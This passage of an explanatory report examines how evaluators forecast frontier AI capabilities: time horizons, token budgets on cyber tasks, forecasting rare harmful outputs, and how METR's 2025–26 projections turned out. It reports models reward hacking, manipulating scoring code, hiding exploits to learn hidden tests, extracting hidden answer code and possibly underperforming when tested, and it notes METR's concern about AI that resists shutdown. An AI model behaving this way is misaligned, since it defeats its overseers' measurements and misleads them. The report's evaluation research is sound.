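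The successful forecasts also compared similar tasks, scored in the same way, on which weaker models already had some success. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used only programming problems and left out the hardest. Ho and colleagues pooled many benchmarks so that no single unusual test could dominate the result. A developer that uses software tasks to predict whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has most of these advantages if the attack consists of similar work. Using written biology questions to predict performance in a laboratory offers few of them, because laboratory work requires skills that the questions don't test.

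The number of separate tasks near the top of the range matters more than the number of attempts at each. Distinguishing an average success rate of 16% from one of 0.6% would have required many more 20-hour projects than METR's two. If the true rate were 16%, a single attempt at each of 17 different projects would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Timing skilled people on 17 such projects would take at least 340 hours of their work, and METR says it has very few tasks that long.

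## How much more the same model can do with better use and more attempts

METR's curves for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show what the model did with METR's software tools, computing budget and scoring rules. Someone with better tools, more money or more patience might get better results from the same model. This difference is called the elicitation gap, and evaluators can estimate it only by improving their own set-up and measuring how much the results change.

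### Better use of a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training. Examples include teaching it to use a web browser, showing it a few solved problems, and generating a hundred answers and submitting the one a checking program rates highest.

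They converted every gain into an equivalent amount of training compute, because benchmarks use different scales. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. They estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

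Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training they needed was typically less than 1% of the original training. In 2023, one such discovery could have used up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, unless Anthropic's evaluators were already using the technique. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer for this reason.

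They based their rough figures on results from other papers, ran no experiments of their own, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often limited to certain tasks. One method of training on human examples and ratings improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it did not help on many other language tests. Developers now build several of these techniques into their models, so applying them to a 2026 model would probably improve it less.

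### Longer runs on cyber tasks

Recent tests mostly vary how long a model may work, which evaluators usually cap in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers tests it ran with the security company Irregular. The paper reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

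Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would cross a 10% threshold at just under 4 million tokens. A developer that tested it only at 2 million would measure a 5% success rate, half the threshold.

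Larger budgets also lengthen time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gain more than older ones, and the trend in time horizons among the past year's models is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Evaluators who test at a small budget can therefore underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

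The 14-hour figure is less certain than the increase. The longest task in the set AISI used in May 2026 would take a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task the models attempted.

AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. But tokens are not the only limit. If they were, raising the cap 20-fold would have let models complete tasks at least 20 times as long, whereas the horizon grew about sevenfold.

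The earlier calculation of when a developer must act used a 1.5-fold allowance. To cover a sevenfold gap, the developer would have to act at a measured horizon of 14 minutes instead of 1 hour 7 minutes. Testing with the larger budget is usually better than leaving such a wide margin. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, though a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each.

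Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a small budget, few attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. An evaluator with limited funds could sensibly stop at the lowest point, but an attacker who can afford some waste could spend more and succeed more often.

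Researchers disagree about how far the gains continue. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks, including The Last Ones, and found no budget at which progress levelled off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that two of five models did level off on The Last Ones. The two were the oldest, which had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which was completing most of the steps.

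Attackers may not need a larger computing budget to make an agent more capable. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversaries improved an agent's capability by more than 40% within a fixed budget.

### Tasks on which longer runs help less

In November 2025, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget it had used, and saw only a modest improvement beyond 5 million. The AISI researchers also found little further gain on software tasks. They gave six models larger budgets than evaluators typically use, with these average results:

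| Benchmark | Kind of work | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
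| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Despite these results, larger budgets can still help with software tasks. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, and AISI reports that raising them from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. AISI also describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not. METR's finding is good evidence about one model on METR's tasks, but a weak basis for assuming that 5 million tokens are enough for other software work.

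AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing whether an exploit works. Cyberattacks often allow such checks, but defence may benefit less. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on a hacking benchmark rose with spending. On a benchmark where agents investigated security records, the best score came at a lower cost, and extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key evidence.

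If an evaluator plots success against budget and the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the model might still improve with different tools or rules. METR tried two alternatives to its usual supporting software for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and both seemed to do worse. With OpenAI's Codex software, the estimated time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main result, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who relied on the developer's tool would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of at least 2.7. A model may also underperform when it recognises that it is being tested.

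### How scoring moved one time horizon

Even with the same model, tools and budget, evaluators have to decide which results count. When METR's staff reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they found seven problematic tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and others designed for tools the agent lacked. They also found 14 runs with *reward hacking*, in which the model cheated to make its attempt look successful. METR's main result includes the seven tasks and counts the 14 runs as failures.

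| Scoring choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leave out the seven problematic tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count reward hacks as successes | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Make both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The horizon almost doubles without any change in the model. At a doubling time of four months, that equals nearly four months of progress. The uncertainty also grows, to a range of 2 to 17.4 hours after both changes. The 14 runs made up only about 4% of the runs METR checked for cheating, but counting them as successes raised the top of the range from about 6 hours to 10.

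METR had good reasons for its main figure. Its staff looked for flawed tasks only among failures, so removing them was bound to favour the model. Removing the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. A model that cheats on a programming task has not shown that it can write the program. In a hacking test, however, a model that gets in by an unintended route may deserve credit, as in the dispute over OpenAI's Cyber Range.

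METR considered even 5 hours 15 minutes far from concerning, so its conclusion did not depend on the scoring. A developer with a four-hour threshold would have had to settle the scoring question before using the result.

### Repeated attempts

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, but only if the attempts are independent. METR's repeated runs of the same tasks were not independent, so an average success rate of 1% is compatible with very different chances of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

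| How success is spread over the tasks | Chance of success within 100 attempts at a random task |
|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 63% |
| 2% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 43% |
| 10% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% |
| 100% on a hundredth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 1% |

These invented cases all have the same average. Evaluators who try each task once cannot tell them apart.

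Repeated attempts have raised measured success rates by much less than they would if the attempts were independent. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, the long run succeeded 67% of the time, and at least one of the ten short runs succeeded 70% of the time. Ten independent runs with even a 20% chance each on every task would have reached 89%. The gains were larger on question-answering tests, including a rise from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models gained less than older ones, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split ten ways.

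The researchers also let models submit several answers within a single run. When a run counted as successful if any answer was right, this raised success by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9 when it did not. Without that feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer.

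Attackers who can see at once whether an attempt worked have the kind of feedback that helped most. They may also be able to choose their targets. In the third row of the table, a hundred attempts at one random task usually fail, but an attacker who moves between tasks will soon reach one on which the model succeeds 10% of the time. A developer should therefore estimate the chance of success on the particular target it is worried about, or on the easiest target if the attacker would accept any victim.

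### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Users also word their requests in many ways. A model may refuse a harmful request in nearly every wording and still answer one version in a hundred thousand. Evaluators who try a thousand wordings will probably miss that version, but users who send millions of requests may find it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such failures before anyone sees them.

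The 14% bound from twenty failures doesn't account for how close each attempt came to succeeding. Jones and colleagues measure this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour when it answers a given query once. This probability can be tiny but still above zero, even for a query the model has refused every time so far.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

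ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1. The next step relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large or very small observations. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three families of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. For high scores in that family, its logarithm is close to a straight line:

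log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. One query in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Evaluators fit the line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use. The researchers justify using the Gumbel family by analogy. A model's errors shrink in a similar pattern during training, and searching through more queries for the worst one resembles further training. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it.

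As an invented example, suppose the elicitation probability is 0.000001 for the top 1-in-100 query and 0.0001 for the top 1-in-1,000 query. The score rises by 0.41 between them, so the forecast adds another 0.41 for each further tenfold step, starting with the top 1-in-10,000 query.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
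| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

An attacker who found the 1-in-100,000 query and sent it a hundred times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the answers were independent. If 100,000 people each sent a different query once, the chance that at least one of them got a harmful answer would be about 12%, assuming the line described all of the queries.

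The forecast is very sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the second measured probability were 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%. Using ten scores reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 harmful chemical or biological topics. They calculated the chance that each query would produce one particular harmful answer. They divided the queries into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments, so that they could compare each forecast from a test set with the worst query in a deployment.

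When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

The straight-line method's average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, compared with about a factor of 250 for the log-normal baseline. Using 1,000 queries in the test instead of 100 reduced the straight-line method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, nearly a factor of five.

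A model can give the same harmful information in many ways. So in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a key piece of information instead of looking for one particular answer. The predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In cases where no test query had at least a 50% chance of eliciting the information but a deployment query did, the method predicted that a deployment query would 75% of the time.

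### When the test queries are unlike real ones

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. An attacker breaks this assumption by studying the model's refusals and changing tactics, and ordinary users can break it by finding new uses for the model after release. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing test queries from past use or a small public trial, but these won't include attacks invented later.

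The method can also fail when the distribution stays the same but the test is too small to include a rare and especially dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts belonged to an unusually effective kind of attack. A random test of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time. When the test contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the weaker attacks.

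The forecast's error has several sources. Random noise in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high under the method's usual settings. If the true relationship isn't a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. Missing a rare kind of query makes it too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real toxic prompts from a public collection of conversations and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In the original study, only 34% of forecasts were too low, but a single set of instructions had generated all the queries on each topic, which may have made them more uniform than real ones. The 34% figure is therefore not a safe guide to real use.

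### Training models to fail more predictably

In the same May 2026 paper, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

This could easily make a model worse, since raising the risk of the test queries can make a low forecast accurate. In one trial without protection against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a query's risk score.

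With that protection, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became almost eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecasts afterwards each reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six. In a simple navigation game with rare traps, the new method reduced it by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to play the game well. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

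The training penalises overestimates as much as underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum reason that an overestimate of unpredictable size is not a reliable safety margin, and that a developer can add a margin to an accurate forecast. Opponents of building pessimism into forecasts argue the same.

The method is still far from use on the most capable models. The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, and the training needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of tasks, which are expensive to collect. A model could also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. For instance, the password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model might have learned to leak the password later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password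 in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

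## How projections over the following months have turned out

Schwarzer and Niekum could score their forecasts immediately because they already had the deployment results they were trying to predict. A forecast about future models can't be scored until those models are available. METR made a forecast of this kind in November 2025, and its deadline has passed.

### How METR projected OpenAI's progress

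METR wanted to know whether OpenAI could develop dangerous models within about six months of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI that can acquire computing resources and keep them when people try to shut it down. Either could arise inside a company before any public release, so METR needed an upper bound on capabilities that also covered models nobody outside OpenAI had seen.

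METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5 also made a projection, but it could hardly have turned out wrong. METR judged that further "incremental" development was unlikely to be dangerous, and defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. The judgement would not have applied to a next model that improved by more than that. METR acknowledged the circularity and switched to projecting over a fixed period of time.

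The new projection took four steps:

1. METR made many alternative versions of its data by drawing at random, with repetition, from its tasks and the models' attempts at them. Statisticians call this a bootstrap. The spread between versions shows how much a result depends on which tasks and attempts happened to be in the data.
2. From each version, it estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself.
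3. It moved the starting point back 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house two months before the release.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one in forty exceeded.

In symbols, each version of the data gives a projection

H(t) = h × 2^((t + 60)/d)

where h is the starting horizon, d the doubling time in days, and t the number of days since the release. With a doubling time of four months, the 60-day shift alone raises the projection by about 40%.

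METR's worst-case estimate was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Different combinations of starting horizon (h) and doubling time (d) produce that figure. Starting from METR's central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every three months to reach it. Starting from the top of METR's range, 5 hours 50 minutes, doubling every six months would be almost enough.

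Best estimates alone, with no 60-day shift, would have given a time horizon of about 4 hours 25 minutes if horizons doubled every seven months, or 6 hours 25 minutes if they doubled every four. METR's bound was therefore two to three times these figures.

METR also gave an outer limit of 20 hours, reasoning that most ways of doing the same extrapolation would give a lower figure. It considered even 20 hours too low for either danger. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything relevant, but the 20-hour limit rests partly on trust, because METR says confidential information it received later supports the limit, and outsiders cannot check that.

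The 97.5% covers only the uncertainty that the resampling captures. METR excluded trend-breaks, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, and did not say how likely they were. It also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### What METR measured by April 2026

By the deadline, METR had published results for three newer OpenAI models, the last of them GPT-5.4 on 10 April. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives that model's horizon as about 5.7 hours, but the article is a weak source because it is labelled as AI-generated and relays an observer's summary. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 as twice GPT-5.2's figure, which puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours. These were OpenAI's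 best published results, and both are less than half of METR's bound.

However, METR had enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and measured some older models again. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, though neither model had changed. If the 224 minutes that Donahue lists for GPT-5.1 are for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that model's horizon rose by 38%.

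Raising the bound by 11% to 55% gives roughly 15 to 21 hours on the new tasks, so OpenAI's six hours is still far below the bound. Six hours on the new tasks is equivalent to about four to five and a half hours on the old ones, which is close to what the best estimates predicted, particularly the one that used the slower, seven-month doubling time.

METR would have reached the same conclusion with either number, so its pessimism did no harm in this case. A developer with a danger threshold of ten hours on the old tasks would have faced a harder choice. Acting on the bound would have raised a false alarm, at least judging by the published models.

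The fair comparison for METR's projection of 13 hours 25 minutes is GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours, because METR made the projection from data in which cheating also counted as failure. According to Smith, the horizon would be about 13 hours, close to the projection, if METR counted as successes the runs in which the model manipulated the scoring code.

### How much that result proves

METR meant the bound to cover everything OpenAI had developed by April, but outsiders can check only what METR measured and published. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and it lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 may well have existed inside OpenAI in April, and a published result for it would have been a better test than the one for GPT-5.4.

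METR's tasks were also poorly suited to showing that the bound had failed. On the new set, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and most of the converted range of 15 to 21 hours lies above that. To see how high a score the original set could support, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task into one hypothetical agent. That agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR suspected of being faulty. A low score could therefore support the projection, but a high score would have been open to dispute because of the tasks.

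Even a clear success in April would be weak evidence that the bound is reliable. A bound that fails one time in 40 had a 97.5% chance of holding, and one that fails one time in four had a 75% chance, so a success favours the first over the second by odds of only 1.3 to 1.

Anthropic's models came closer to METR's limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. The Mythos estimate is above the original limit, though after the conversion to the new tasks it could be above or below it. Neither result counts against METR's projection, which used the growth rate of OpenAI's models alone. But anyone worried about the most capable model from any company needed a projection that covered every leading developer.

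Results from a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are also inconclusive. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR (2026) reports that in one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

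An evaluator can count such runs as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. METR says the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats the cheating, and it suspects that the prompts in its test software also affect how often models cheat.

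One of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 hours 18 minutes, below the April bound. Judging by GPT-5.4's two figures, treating the same runs differently could put GPT-5.6 Sol above that bound. The bound also rises with time, so it would have been higher by June.

### Doubling times that changed with the data

METR's projection depended on a growth rate, and the published growth rates have changed more than once. The new tasks METR introduced in January 2026 barely changed the estimated doubling time since 2019, because METR had to reuse its old results for the earliest models. For recent years, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling times considerably.

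| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, old or new tasks | 196 days | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about two after six months and almost five after a year. A forecaster who wants to stay below a danger line for six months can cover that difference with a twofold margin, but one who plans a year ahead has to decide which past years are the best guide.

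The new tasks made progress look faster because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, for instance, fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but the time estimates for the longest tasks have a weak basis, since people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more.

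METR's curve-fitting correction in March then had the opposite effect, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a smaller effect on earlier models.

METR's original paper discussed two trends in models' horizons, a long-run doubling time of seven months and a more recent one of about four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Over the following year, the first trend would have taken the leading model to about 3 hours 20 minutes and the second to eight hours. METR then measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, above both projections.

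Lee reports that METR's range for that model is 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the seven-month forecast. The evidence against the four-month trend is much weaker. The seven-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which excludes METR's published tasks, is a little below that trend. GPT-5.4 was also below it a month later. David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

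The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward.

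This was a modest trend-break. If growth speeds up by 40%, a seven-month doubling time becomes five months. After six months, the horizon is 27% longer than the old trend predicts, which is well within METR's margin. After two years, it is 2.6 times as long. A six-month projection can therefore stay within the margin despite a break of this size, even though METR's calculation did not allow for one. A much larger break could exceed the margin, and the 2024 case doesn't show how likely such a break is.

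Doubling times are useful for forecasting only if each doubling requires a similar improvement in the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating how difficult tasks are for AI without assuming a fixed relationship between difficulty and the time a task takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore has to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

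The earlier calculation of when a developer must act assumed that each doubling between 40 minutes and eight hours was an equal step. Fithian's result supports that assumption, because the whole range lies above 30 minutes. By Lee's figures, the leading models' time horizons rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months, but most of that rise was below 30 minutes, where Fithian's result implies that doublings are easier. From 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they doubled every three and a half months, or every five if the true figure was 5 hours. So if Fithian is right, the models' underlying ability has accelerated more than their time horizons suggest.

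### Forecasts that ran low

Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest horizon then was about five hours. Extrapolating from past growth gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median at 24 hours because the recent, faster trend might continue. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

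She withdrew the forecast a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, after METR's result for Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. That persuaded her more than the 12-hour figure, which she didn't take literally. She no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

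Horizons must double about every 100 days to grow from 12 hours to 100 in ten months. At METR's three doubling times for the new tasks, a 12-hour horizon would grow over the same period to 35 hours (doubling every 196 days), 60 hours (131 days) or 128 hours (89 days). Cotra had in effect assumed that the trend since 2024 would continue, starting from a very uncertain measurement.

She also gave a reason horizons might grow faster than any past trend. A team can usefully divide up a month-long project but not an hour of debugging. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a longer project while others did the pieces, and together they could keep making progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because planning a clean division can itself take months, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

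METR counts a task as long only if nobody can trivially split it into shorter ones, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task. If most month-long projects turn out to be bundles of shorter tasks, a time horizon measured by how many hours one person working alone would need could rise sharply without an equally large gain in ability. Cotra mentions a colleague's suggestion to measure difficulty by how long a large team would need instead.

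*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, made the opposite forecast at around the same time. It put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets, and growth would slow because developers could no longer increase that share of computing much faster than their total spending. The forecast period still has more than a year left.

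Cotra's 100-hour forecast may be hard to score because it is far above the 16-hour limit of METR's May 2026 tasks. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Another central forecast was too low, by a clearer margin. A project called Think Fast measured how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it projected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tasks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model solved nearly all of them, so the paper gives only a rough estimate of between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even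 the low end exceeds the 2028 forecast, and the likely range includes the end-of-decade forecast.

### Forecasts that ran high

AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario from 2025, described much faster progress than METR's trend. When GPT-5 came out that August, tdo (2025) listed its new results in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, and other users compared them with the scenario. One user read the scenario's graph as showing that models should be able to complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks at that rate.

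By November, METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 30 minutes on the old tasks, and Donahue's list gives 51 minutes on the new ones. The scenario was therefore five to eight times too high on this measure. Some of METR's alternative curves would double recent models' 80% horizons, but the doubled horizons would still be well short of four hours.

Another user compared the scenario with results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best score was about 64% when AI 2027 appeared, and the scenario projected 85% by the end of August. The actual score was 75%, so models had made about half of the projected gain. Both comparisons rely on forum users' readings of the scenario. AI 2027 describes a single path in detail, so it is neither a median forecast nor an upper bound.

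Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real research work. This is a different quantity from the length of tasks AI can complete on benchmarks, so the same forecast can be too low for benchmarks and too high for real work.

| Forecast | Kind | Predicted | Result | Error |
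|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2025 | Upper bound | OpenAI's models below 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 | About 6 hours, on new tasks | Held for the models measured |
| Seven-month trend, from February 2025 | Central | About 3 hours 20 minutes by February 2026 | About 12 hours (range 5 to 66) | Low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Central | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by May | Low in her own view, not yet scored |
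| Cotra, February 2026 | Central | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Beyond the reach of METR's May tasks | Not yet scored |
| Think Fast, 2026 | Central | 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 | Low |
| AI 2027, 80% horizon | Scenario | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 30 to 51 minutes | High |
| AI 2027, SWE-bench | Scenario | 85% by the end of August 2025 | 75% that month | High |

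### Why this record gives no error rate

Two of the central forecasts have clearly been too low, both parts of the AI 2027 scenario were too high, and the only upper bound held. Four misses out of five is not a reliable error rate for forecasts of AI capability, because people rarely write about a forecast that is coming true. Cotra went back to her forecast early because it already looked wrong, and the LessWrong users checked AI 2027 when a prominent new model fell short of it.

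Suppose ten out of 100 forecasts miss badly. If people write about half of those but only one in twenty of the others, readers will hear of five bad misses and four or five other forecasts. At least half of the forecasts they know about will be bad misses, although the true rate is 10%.

The forecasts in the table also share causes of error. Four of the seven use the 50% time horizon from METR's tasks, so a change in those tasks would affect all four. Another acceleration like the one in 2024 would make every forecast based on an older trend too low at the same time. Counting each forecast as separate evidence would therefore exaggerate how much we have learned from them. Pooling central forecasts with bounds would also be misleading, because a good median forecast is too low about half the time, while a good 97.5% bound is too low only about 2.5% of the time.

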